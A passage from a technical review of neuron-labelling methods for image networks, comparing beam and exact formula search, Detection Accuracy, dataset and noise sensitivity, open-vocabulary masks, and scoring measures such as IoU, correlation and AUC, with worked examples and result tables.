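Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops concepts that score poorly alone but would do well in combination. Checking every formula is impractical because three operators and Broden's 1,198 concepts give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) estimates that an exhaustive search would take some 400 million hours. At the paper's assumed speed of 0.005 seconds per formula, however, it would take about 21,000 hours, still more than two years for one kernel.

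Their algorithm avoids most of this work by calculating the highest and lowest IoU that a formula could have, using only pixel counts. In the example above, tennis courts share 30 pixels with the kernel and have 30 outside it, and baseball fields share 25 and have 25 outside it. If their masks might overlap, "tennis court OR baseball field" could share 30 to 55 pixels with the kernel and have 30 to 55 outside it. Its IoU must lie between 30/155 = 0.19 and 55/130 = 0.42. If another formula is certain to score above 0.42, the algorithm discards this one without building its mask. It calculates similar limits for all the longer formulas that start with the same concepts, so it can discard whole groups at once. It returns the best formula with up to three different concepts, added one at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT.

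On Broden, this exact search took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 kernel, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. La Rosa and colleagues had already used a similar upper limit in 2023 to speed up beam search. Their version takes less than two minutes per kernel and returns the same formula as ordinary beam search, so it can miss the optimum in the same cases.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared beam search with the exact search on three networks. The IoUs in the table are means over the kernels for which the two searches returned different formulas:

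| Network | Different formula | Different formula and lower IoU | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin count every formula that differs from the exact result as a failure of beam search, but some of these formulas have the same IoU as the exact result. For one kernel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so both formulas cover the same pixels. They rightly point out that the first formula suggests something about ball pits that the data can't confirm. Finding the highest IoU doesn't solve this problem, because both formulas have the same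 IoU.

When beam search missed a better formula, it lost only about 5% to 7% of the score on average, but in most of these cases the two formulas contained different concepts. If two such formulas score 0.073 and 0.077, the scores give little reason to prefer one over the other, so the exact wording of either deserves little weight.

### Detection Accuracy

The search picks the formula with the highest IoU, so a comparison by IoU will nearly always favour the longer formula. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco proposed a different measure for the comparison:

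Detection Accuracy = images in which the kernel fires on the label / images that contain the label.

An image counts as detected if the activation mask and the label's mask share any pixels. Detection Accuracy therefore ignores how much of the label the kernel covers. It also leaves out the part of the union where the kernel fires outside the label, because Makinwa and colleagues wanted to know only how consistently a kernel detects what its label describes. In the six-image example from the Net2Vec section, the kernel fires on the concept in two of the four images that contain it, so its Detection Accuracy is 0.50.

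La Rosa and colleagues use the same name for the share of the label's pixels on which the kernel fires, which is recall and equals 34/100 = 0.34 in the same example. They call the count of images "Samples Coverage". Published values under the shared name are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

Makinwa and colleagues compared single concepts with three-concept formulas for every kernel in the last layer of four networks. The table shows how often the formula scored higher:

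| Network | Formula has the higher IoU | Formula has the higher Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 43% |

They conclude that Detection Accuracy is a fairer measure of explanations because it doesn't favor longer ones. But arithmetic alone would produce much of this result. Suppose a kernel fires on 40 of 50 tennis courts and 30 of 50 baseball fields, each in a separate photograph. Its Detection Accuracy is 0.80 for tennis courts, 0.60 for baseball fields and 70/100 = 0.70 for "tennis court OR baseball field". When two concepts never appear in the same image, the pair's score lies between the two single scores, so adding the weaker concept lowers the score even if the kernel responds to both.

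A larger problem is that Detection Accuracy ignores false alarms. A kernel that fired on a small spot in every image would have a perfect Detection Accuracy for every scene label, because a scene's mask covers the whole image. Most of the single-concept labels that La Rosa and colleagues obtained for ResNet-18 were scenes, so this matters in practice. Detection Accuracy is useful alongside precision, but it can't replace IoU as evidence that a kernel responds to one thing and not to others.

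Makinwa and colleagues also offer evidence that their measure is more informative about the network. For each kernel in ResNet-18, they measured the network's accuracy on the images that contained the kernel's label and activated the kernel. With single-concept labels, this accuracy correlated at 0.58 with Detection Accuracy and at only 0.04 with IoU. With three-concept formulas, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12. However, the network would classify easily recognised scenes more accurately, and its kernels would probably also fire on them more consistently, so the correlation doesn't show that the labels are better.

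When the researchers used Detection Accuracy to choose the label from the beam, 438 of the 512 kernels received a single concept, and the correlations with accuracy fell. Detection Accuracy worked better as a stopping rule, ending the search once a longer formula no longer improved it. This left 245 kernels with a single concept. For 179 of them, the researchers judged that the concept summed up the longer formula from the ordinary search. The other 66 had a single concept only because longer formulas failed to improve the score.

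### Labels for weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues applied the formula search to the whole range of a kernel's activations. They collected all of a kernel's non-zero activations over the dataset and divided them into five groups with K-Means, which puts each value in the group with the closest average. The smallest and largest values in each group define an activation range. The activation mask for a range consists of the pixels where the enlarged map lies between these two values. For each range, the search finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest pooled IoU, so each kernel gets five labels. With ten or fifteen ranges, many labels were repeated.

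The ResNet-18 results below are averages over kernels. Precision and recall are calculated over pixels, and La Rosa and colleagues call them "Activation Coverage" and "Detection Accuracy", respectively. The last column gives the share of 128 kernels that received what they call a default label.

| Activations | IoU | Precision | Recall | Default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
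| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | not reported |

The weakest range has by far the highest IoU, but its labels are nearly meaningless. They are mostly combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across kernels. To find out where these labels came from, La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, where every range, including the strongest, received labels of this kind. These are the default labels, which the search returns when the activations are unrelated to the image's content.

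Chance overlap is higher for labels that cover more pixels, so the search joins the most common colours with OR. Suppose three colours cover half of all pixels and the activation range covers a third. Random firing then gives an IoU of (1/6)/(1/2 + 1/3 − 1/6) = 0.25, close to the 0.27 in the table. A cutoff of 0.04 is therefore too low to rule out chance for a range this wide. La Rosa and Gilpin say the exact search also becomes much slower on such ranges because so many formulas score about the same.

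The untrained networks also provide the control that was missing in 2020. If the search returned object names for any set of activations, it would have done so for these networks too. The specific labels for the strong activations of trained kernels must therefore come at least partly from training. But La Rosa and colleagues don't compare the scores of trained and untrained networks, so the control doesn't show how much of a formula's IoU is due to chance.

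The default labels belong to activations near zero, which are not always the lowest. In a DenseNet-161 layer where activations can be negative, the middle range received default labels in 95% of cases, and the lowest and highest ranges in 5% each. Strongly negative activations can therefore also correspond to specific concepts, and a score based only on the highest activations would miss those concepts.

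In ResNet-18, the ranges above the default ones often form a progression. Weaker activations match general things such as buildings or sky, which often surround the object that produces the strongest activations. Kernel 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. For other kernels, the subject changes across the labels. Those of kernel 368 include windmills, closets and amusement parks.

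The size of the activation ranges can't fully explain the change in labels. A larger activation mask favours common concepts, but when La Rosa and colleagues took equally large shares of activations from the top and bottom of the distribution, the two sets still received different proportions of colour, object and scene labels.

La Rosa and colleagues also judged by hand that about 85% of 128 kernels respond to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the top 0.5% of activations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because five labels give a kernel more chances than one to match something unrelated, and because La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgement as subjective.

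The pattern of scores doesn't depend on human annotations either. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) took the concept masks from a segmentation model, and the mean IoU still fell from 0.21 in the weakest activation range to 0.08 in the strongest.

A label based on the top 0.5% describes only a kernel's strongest activations, but the next layer receives all of them. ResNet-18 averages each 7-by-7 activation map before it classifies the image. If one position has an activation of 20, 40 others have 2 and the rest have 0, the weak activations contribute 80% of the average, even though the label may be based only on the strong one. When La Rosa and colleagues masked each range of activations in turn, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed for the weakest range and between 11.6% and 13.8% for the others. Masking only the top 0.5% changed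 12.9%. Since the top 0.5% covers far fewer positions than most of the ranges, a single strong activation probably matters more than a single weak one. But the weaker activations together affect the network's predictions, so a kernel labelled "street" from its top 0.5% may influence many predictions for images without a street.

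## The same kernels scored on other images and other labels

A kernel's score depends on which images the researchers showed the network and which concepts people had labeled in them. *Network Dissection* warns that a kernel matching a concept absent from the Broden dataset "will not score well for interpretability". Such a kernel may also pass the 0.04 cutoff for a different concept that partly overlaps with what it responds to, and so receive the wrong label.

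### One network, two collections of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran *Network Dissection* twice on the last layer of the same ResNet-18, trained to classify scenes from Places365. The first run used the 19,733 photographs of ADE20k and the second used the 10,103 photographs of Pascal, both part of Broden. They then compared the labels from the two runs for the 123 kernels that passed the 0.04 cutoff on both datasets.

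According to the main text, 60 of the 123 kernels received very different labels. The appendix gives the number as 69, so between 44% and 51% of the kernels kept the same or a similar label. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged similarity by reading the labels, without a formal rule. Only 24 kernels in their full list have identical labels. Some of the other pairs are synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane" (five kernels) or "autobus" and "bus" (two). But the researchers also counted "runway" and "airplane" as similar, although these concepts cover different pixels. The clear mismatches include kernel 239, whose label changed from "pool table" to "horse", and kernel 257, whose label changed from "tent" to "bus".

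Even kernels that kept their label often had very different scores:

| Kernel | Label on both datasets | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Boat | 0.043 | 0.213 |
| 43 | Bed | 0.151 | 0.075 |
| 222 | Grass | 0.105 | 0.046 |
| 348 | Mountain | 0.058 | 0.125 |
| 445 | Car | 0.201 | 0.093 |

The bed kernel seems to be a much better detector than the boat kernel on ADE20k, but a much worse one on Pascal. The kernels are the same in both cases, so changing the images can reverse the ranking of kernels within a single network.

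Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The same concept can also look different in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

The researchers also considered whether each of the 69 kernels responded to several unrelated things, but rejected this explanation because only seven scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. That test is too strict, because a concept that is common in one dataset may be too rare in the other for any kernel to reach 0.04. Each of the 69 kernels passed the cutoff for one label on ADE20k and for the other on Pascal, so many may well respond to both concepts.

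The comparison also leaves out every kernel that passed on only one of the datasets. Whether those kernels counted as detectors depended on the choice of images.

Combinations of kernels also depend on the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one set of weights over the layer from ADE20k and another from Pascal. Both sets recognised the concepts reasonably well, but the cosine similarity between them averaged below 0.1 (identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0).

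They recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images, and propose a way to check the resemblance. They retrained only the network's final classification layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's scene predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure ADE20k is the better match for a Places365 network, though an imperfect one. The advice makes sense for someone who wants to know what a kernel does in normal use. A label from unfamiliar images can still be correct, and it may matter more if the network will later see such images. The study applied *Network Dissection* to only one network, so the share of changed labels could be quite different for others.

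### Noise in the probe images

Labels can change even when the photographs stay the same apart from slight noise. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the images in Broden and labelled the kernels of a VGG-16 again. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and even at 0.05 the images looked unchanged. The concept masks stayed the same, so any new label came from a change in the network's activations. These are the shares of kernels whose label changed:

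| Layer | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 0% | 1% |
| conv4_3 | 1% | 6% |
| conv5_3 | 6% | 18% |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 28% at a noise level of 0.02, but that is for MILAN, which generates a free-form description of a kernel from the images that activate it most strongly. IoU labels were considerably more stable, perhaps because they are based on the whole dataset. The type of noise also matters. With another type at a level of 0.05, about 42% of the IoU labels in conv5_3 changed.

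A kernel's label can change even when its behaviour changes little. *Network Dissection* labels each kernel with its highest-scoring concept, however small the lead. A shift of 0.002 in either score can change the label of a kernel that scores 0.060 for "sofa" and 0.059 for "armchair", but not the label of one that scores 0.20 for "sofa" and 0.05 for the next concept. Srivastava and colleagues count a switch from "sofa" to "armchair" the same as one from "sofa" to "bus", so their percentages don't show how many kernels received a misleading label. Reporting the second-best concept and its score would show how fragile each label is.

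Deliberate changes have a far greater effect than random noise. Srivastava and colleagues changed more than 80% of the labels in the higher layers by altering fewer than 10% of the images. One kernel's label changed from "bus" to "bed" with an IoU of 0.17, which is high by the standards of *Network Dissection*, so a high score doesn't protect against manipulation. The risk is greatest when an auditor has to rely on probe images supplied by the network's developer.

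### How many images a label needs

Probe images are only a sample of the images a network could see, so some labels would differ with another sample from the same source. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives a limit on the resulting error. For simplicity, it treats each image as a single yes or no for the kernel and for the concept. If there are C candidate concepts, then with probability 1 − δ no measured IoU differs from its true value by more than

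r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of images on which the kernel fires or the concept appears. The winning concept's true IoU is then at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a δ of 5% and 1,000 such images for each concept, r is 0.073. The winning concept could therefore score 0.15 below the best one, a gap larger than most detectors' scores. Reducing this possible gap to 0.01 would take about 216,000 images, over three times as many as Broden has. The number of concepts matters less, since r would still be 0.043 with only one.

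This is a worst-case limit, and typical errors are much smaller. When the true IoU is 0.05, scores from different samples of 1,000 images have a standard deviation of about 0.007. That is still enough to make the ranking of two concepts with true scores of 0.050 and 0.055 unreliable.

The paper therefore proposes reporting a set of labels instead of one. The procedure draws 100 new datasets from the original by picking images at random with replacement, and labels the kernel on each. The set contains the most frequent labels, enough to cover at least 95 of the 100 datasets. In a ResNet-50, labels from *Network Dissection* varied less between datasets than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches kernels to words with an image-and-text model.

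Reporting a set of labels is more honest than reporting only the top-scoring one, but it can't reveal the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Every resample of Pascal contains many animals, so a kernel could be labelled "horse" in all 100 runs and still be labelled "pool table" on ADE20k. The paper's guarantee that the set contains the right concept holds only if that concept is in the vocabulary.

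### Masks from segmentation models

La Rosa and Gilpin tried to remove the dependence on a fixed list of concepts by using an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for any concept a user names, including ones it never saw in training. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel of the probe images to the most likely concept on the list, producing one mask per concept. These masks replace the human annotations in the usual formula search over five activation ranges. A user can keep several lists, such as one for bird species and another for parts of birds, and each pixel then gets one concept from each list.

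The benefit is clearest when a suitable labelled dataset doesn't exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species from the CUB dataset. With ADE20K and its human labels, the kernels' strongest activations matched concepts such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328), which is irrelevant to recognising birds. With bird photographs and open-vocabulary masks, the labels named species, colours and body parts. In a study with 100 participants, ratings of the labels' relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 on a scale of 1 to 5, but ratings of how well the labels matched the highlighted regions rose only from 3.17 to 3.32.

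Changing the source of the masks can also change the score a lot. The table shows average results for 50 kernels of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using VOC2012 images. Detection Accuracy here means recall over pixels. The "closed" model, Mask2Former, is limited to the concepts in its training data, while the five models below it are open-vocabulary.

| Source of the masks | IoU, weakest range | Precision, weakest range | Detection Accuracy, weakest range | IoU, strongest range |
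|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.077 | 9% | 0.362 | 0.077 |
| Mask2Former (closed) | 0.193 | 28% | 0.385 | 0.084 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.189 | 28% | 0.377 | 0.051 |
| SCAN | 0.209 | 32% | 0.371 | 0.055 |
| SED | 0.238 | 41% | 0.366 | 0.051 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.269 | 50% | 0.369 | 0.058 |
| OpenSeed | 0.276 | 52% | 0.370 | 0.057 |

In the weakest range, replacing the human masks with those from OpenSeed more than triples the IoU, but it doesn't make the labels better. The annotators of VOC2012 outlined only 20 kinds of object and left everything else as background. Most open-vocabulary models have to assign every pixel to something on the list, so their masks cover much more of each image. If a kernel's firing is unrelated to the image's content, larger masks raise precision but leave recall the same. The table shows this pattern. La Rosa and colleagues had already found that the labels for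 the weakest activations are mostly meaningless.

For the strongest activations, the order reverses, and all five open-vocabulary models score below the human annotators. The models' larger masks include many pixels where the kernel doesn't fire, so recall falls from 0.106 to between 0.058 and 0.070. Whether the score rises or falls therefore depends on the activation range, and no single correction would make the two kinds of score comparable.

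On ADE20K, where people labelled nearly everything in each image, the source of the masks matters much less. In the strongest range, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks, 0.065 with Mask2Former and 0.079 with CAT-Seg. Despite the similar scores, the human and CAT-Seg masks led to the same concepts in only 56% of cases in that range. Many of the differences are small, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others come from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

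The segmentation model's mistakes add a new source of error to the scores. When the right word is missing from the list, the model assigns the pixels to some other concept, which changes that concept's score too. If the list contains both "animal" and "cat", the choice between them is arbitrary for every cat. The segmentation model and the network under study also both learned from photographs, so they may confuse the same things. If both mistake tanks for arcade machines, their masks will overlap, and the kernel will get a good score for the wrong label. Human annotators make errors as well, but probably not the same ones as a neural network.

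Users can inspect the results and add missing words. One kernel had the label "trade name", and its score improved after La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts such as "shop window". Adding words directly addresses the original warning about Broden. However, a user who chooses words after seeing the kernel's activations will tend to pick ones that fit those images, so the new label needs a test on images the user hasn't seen.

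### Comparing networks and comparing papers

A comparison between networks is much safer if they share the same probe images. La Rosa and Gilpin scored three networks trained on Places365 with the same ADE20K images. For the strongest activations, the mean IoUs were:

| Network | Human masks | Mask2Former | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
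| DenseNet-161 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

The networks rank in the same order in every column, so here changing the source of the labels doesn't change the ranking. This experiment doesn't show whether changing the images would. A stable ranking was also more likely here because all three networks learned from the same kind of photograph, so the scenes in ADE20K probably don't suit one of them better than the others.

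Scores from different datasets are much harder to compare. With human labels, the strongest activations of the same ResNet-18 had a mean IoU of 0.050 on Cityscapes, 0.070 on ADE20K, 0.078 on COCO-Stuff and 0.098 on a version of ADE20K with 847 classes. Some of this variation comes from the choice of kernels, since most of these means cover only 50 randomly chosen kernels. Still, the gap between the network's lowest and highest scores is as large as the gap between AlexNet and DenseNet-161 on ADE20K. If one paper reports 0.05 on street scenes and another reports 0.10 on ADE20K, the difference could come entirely from the images and their labels.

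## Tests of the scoring measures themselves

A kernel's score depends on the measure as well as on the images and labels. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by damaging a correct label and checking whether its score fell.

Their framework treats every evaluation as a comparison of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each image and one of whether each image shows the concept. The concept labels may come from annotators, paid raters or another model's predictions, and the entries may stand for pixels or words instead of images. A measure turns the two lists into one number. Nineteen earlier studies fit this framework, including *Network Dissection* and the 2014 study with 60 images per kernel. Most used one or two measures without explaining the choice.

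### The "pets" example

Suppose a dataset has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the first three, so "pet" is the right label. Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper swaps the names of precision and recall.)

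Precision gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because every image on which the unit fires shows an animal. Recall gives "pet" and "dog" the same score, because the unit fires on every dog. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other labels. The order of the wrong labels depends on the images, though. Without the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would have an IoU of 3/4 and score higher than "dog".

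### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that work for any measure:

1. Take a unit and the concept that describes it best, and calculate the score.
2. For the missing-labels test, delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The result resembles a label that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pet unit.
3. For the extra-labels test, keep all the positive labels and add new ones to random images until there are about twice as many. The result resembles a label that is too broad, like "animal".
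4. Calculate the score again, on a scale from 0 to 1, and check whether it fell by more than 0.001.

A measure passes if the score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests. The researchers used real units from eight settings, with both image and language networks, and simulated units that fire on exactly the images that show the concept. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell:

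| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |

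Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the activations and the concept labels. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For AUC, average precision and balanced accuracy, the table gives the versions the paper calls "inverse", which treat the concept as the ground truth and the unit as its detector.

A small example shows why some measures fail. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 1,000 images, exactly the 10 that show the concept, so every measure gives it a perfect score. The missing-labels test then removes the label from five of those images. Precision and IoU fall to 0.50, but recall stays at 1 because the unit fires on all five images that are still labeled. Accuracy falls only to 0.995, because 995 images still match. AUC and balanced accuracy fall only to 0.9975, because the five apparent false alarms are few compared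 with the 990 images on which the unit correctly doesn't fire.

After the extra-labels test, 20 images have the label and the unit fires on 10 of them. Precision stays at 1, recall and IoU fall to 0.50, and AUC falls to 0.75.

The failures get worse as concepts get rarer. If b is the base rate, the missing-labels test lowers the AUC of a perfect unit by

b / (2(2 − b)),

with ties counted as half. That is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of images but only 0.00025 for one in 0.1%. IoU falls by 0.50 in both cases, because its formula leaves out the images that have neither the concept nor any firing. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 for any rare concept. Informedness fails along with balanced accuracy, and so does the plain difference between average activations, which resembles CCMAS.

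Average precision has the opposite weakness. In the extra-labels test, it falls by about 0.5 − b for a perfect unit, so it hardly changes when the concept appears in half of the images. Doubling the labels then labels nearly every image, so any ranking looks perfect. Few concepts are that common, so this rarely matters.

Random deletions and additions only simulate labels that are too narrow or too broad, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. IoU still fell for 91.6% of units with the narrower label and for 99.8% with the broader one.

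### Top images and generated images

A score based only on the most strongly activating images is a form of precision, so adding labels to other images can't lower it, and it fails the extra-labels test completely. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on such a score by itself.

Adding a few random images to a sample of the strongest activations doesn't solve the problem. Some studies of language models take half of their sample from the strongest activations and half at random. In the tests, correlation calculated from 25 images of each kind fell for only 60.3% of real units when extra labels were added, because the extra labels often miss all 25 random images. If a concept appears in 1% of images, doubling its labels gives a random image a 1% chance of receiving a new one. The chance that at least one of 25 random images receives one is 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%, and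 in the simulation the score fell in 22.6% of runs. Researchers can still sample images with strong activations more heavily if they weight each image to correct for it.

Generated images cause the opposite bias. Several methods ask an image generator for pictures of a concept and compare the unit's activations on these with those on ordinary photographs. Some of the photographs also show the concept but count as negatives, so some labels are missing. Researchers usually score such data with AUC or a difference in averages, which are insensitive to missing labels and therefore favour labels for the unit that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated images, measuring precision with human raters on the strongest real images, and combining the two into F1.

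### Units with known concepts

A good measure must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a measure is good. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the measures on units whose meaning is known, mostly output units that stand for a class. They scored every pair of unit and concept, ranked the pairs and calculated how consistently the correct ones came first, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, recall 0.80, AUC 0.76, average precision 0.69 and precision 0.67.

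IoU was barely better than recall at finding the right label, although recall fails the missing-labels test. Average precision may have done poorly because its chance level equals the concept's base rate, so a common concept can score fairly high with an unrelated unit. The researchers think correlation beat IoU because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the measures that pass both tests and prefer correlation among them. Cosine similarity also passes and reached 0.87 on the known units, but it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in one network reduced cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left correlation's unchanged. The researchers also recommend evaluating a label on different images from those used to find it.

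These results don't transfer fully to *Network Dissection*. The tests used one activation per image, and the researchers generally chose the threshold that worked best for each measure on a small set of units. *Network Dissection* compares pixels and fixes the threshold at 0.5%. Suppose a kernel fires on 0.5% of pixels, all of them blue, and blue covers 10% of the dataset. Its IoU is 0.050, and it falls only to 0.048 if half of the blue pixels, chosen at random, lose their label. Half of the kernel's pixels now count as errors, but the number of labeled pixels outside the activation mask also falls by about half, which nearly cancels the loss. For concepts much larger than the mask, pixelwise IoU is therefore almost as insensitive to missing labels as recall is.

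### INVERT and the AUC

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, proposed a method called INVERT that replaces IoU with AUC. It needs only a list of the concepts in each image, with no outlines. For a convolutional kernel, INVERT usually averages the activation map into one number f per image and then calculates

AUC = (1 / (n₁ · n₀)) · Σ_x Σ_y [f(x) < f(y)],

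where y runs over the n₁ images with the concept and x over the n₀ images without it. The bracket is 1 if the image with the concept has the higher activation and 0 otherwise. If two lamp images have activations of 9 and 4 and three other images have 5, 3 and 1, the lamp image has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A kernel that ignores the concept scores about 0.5. The kernel's label is the concept, or the formula of concepts, with the highest AUC.

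AUC comes with a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test. It gives the probability of an AUC at least this far from 0.5 if the activations on both groups of images followed the same distribution. Without a real relation, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀) ).

In the validation set of ImageNet, each class has 50 of the 50,000 images, so the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.041 and an AUC above 0.58 is significant at the 5% level. But Bykov and colleagues choose the best of 1,473 labels (1,000 classes and 473 broader categories) and then test the winner at that same level. About 74 labels would pass for a kernel unrelated to any of them. Dividing 5% by the number of labels would raise the threshold to about 0.67 for a single class. A strong label would still pass, but the published test does almost nothing to rule out a weak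 one.

Bykov and colleagues also compared INVERT with *Network Dissection* on output units, where the correct label is known. For a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet, INVERT found the right class for 86.9% of units and *Network Dissection* for 19.1%. On two networks that locate objects in images, the two methods did about equally well. The gap on ImageNet may come mostly from the settings. The researchers used 20,000 images, about 20 per class, so a unit that fires on 0.5% of them fires on 100, at least 80 of which show other classes. A similar class whose objects fill more of the picture can easily have a higher IoU than the correct class.

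### Why "ocean" has an IoU of zero

Bykov and colleagues use kernel 205 in the third block of a ResNet-18 to show a limitation of IoU. The kernel's highest IoU is with "car", but its highest AUC is with "ocean". Its IoU with "ocean" is 0, although ocean images are among those that activate it most.

They don't explain the zero, but their definitions suggest a reason. "Most activating" refers to the average over the activation map, while IoU counts only pixels above a high threshold. Suppose the map has 196 positions and the threshold is 5. On an ocean image, the kernel's activation is 2 everywhere, so the average is 2 and no pixel passes the threshold. On an image with a car, it is 10 at four positions on the car and 0 elsewhere, so the average is about 0.2, but those four positions pass the threshold. The AUC would be higher for "ocean" and the IoU higher for "car".

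The kernel responds weakly to large areas of ocean and strongly to small parts of cars, so both labels could be correct. Which label is more useful depends on whether the next layers respond mainly to the kernel's average activation or to its peaks. The example shows that a zero IoU doesn't rule out a strong relation between a kernel and a concept, though it doesn't show that IoU is wrong.

IoU and AUC often disagree. In the last block of the ResNet-18, single-concept labels from *Network Dissection* have a mean IoU of 0.058 and a mean AUC of 0.84, while those from INVERT have a mean IoU of 0.006 and a mean AUC of 0.90. In the third block, the labels with the highest IoU have a mean AUC of 0.55, close to chance. Their mean IoU is 0.012, so most of them would also fail the 0.04 cutoff.

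### Rare concepts

AUC's weakness with rare concepts matters most when researchers use AUC to choose a kernel's label. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, about 500 images without the concept rank above each image with it. Rare concepts are also more likely to get a high AUC by chance. For an unrelated concept shown in only ten images, the standard deviation of AUC is 0.09, so the best of several hundred such concepts could reach almost 0.8.

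The gap between AUC and IoU widens when INVERT is allowed to combine two concepts into a formula. In the last ResNet-18 block, its mean AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.997, while its mean IoU falls from 0.006 to 0.002. A formula such as "A AND B" may describe only a handful of images, and if these happen to rank near the top by activation, the AUC is close to 1. Many of the formulas probably describe such small groups rather than what the kernel generally detects.

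Bykov and colleagues recognise that their method favours narrow labels, and they let users set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one kernel, the method chose the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, it chose a broader label for public transport and motor vehicles, and the AUC fell to 0.82. The user still has to decide how broad the label should be.

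The next table compares the measures on a unit with the butterfly example's 94% hit rate and 3% false-positive rate. The unit outputs only yes or no, so AUC counts ties as half.

| Measure | Concept in 10% of images | Concept in 0.1% of images | Needs an activation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.74 | 0.03 | Yes |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.84 | 0.17 | No |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | No |
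| Average precision | 0.74 | 0.03 | No |

The unit's behavior on images with the concept is the same in both columns, and so is its behavior on images without it. AUC therefore doesn't change, and it is suited to measuring how well the unit separates the two groups. The other scores fall with the base rate, as precision does, and are better for judging whether the label describes the images on which the unit fires. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing.

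### Human ratings beyond the top images

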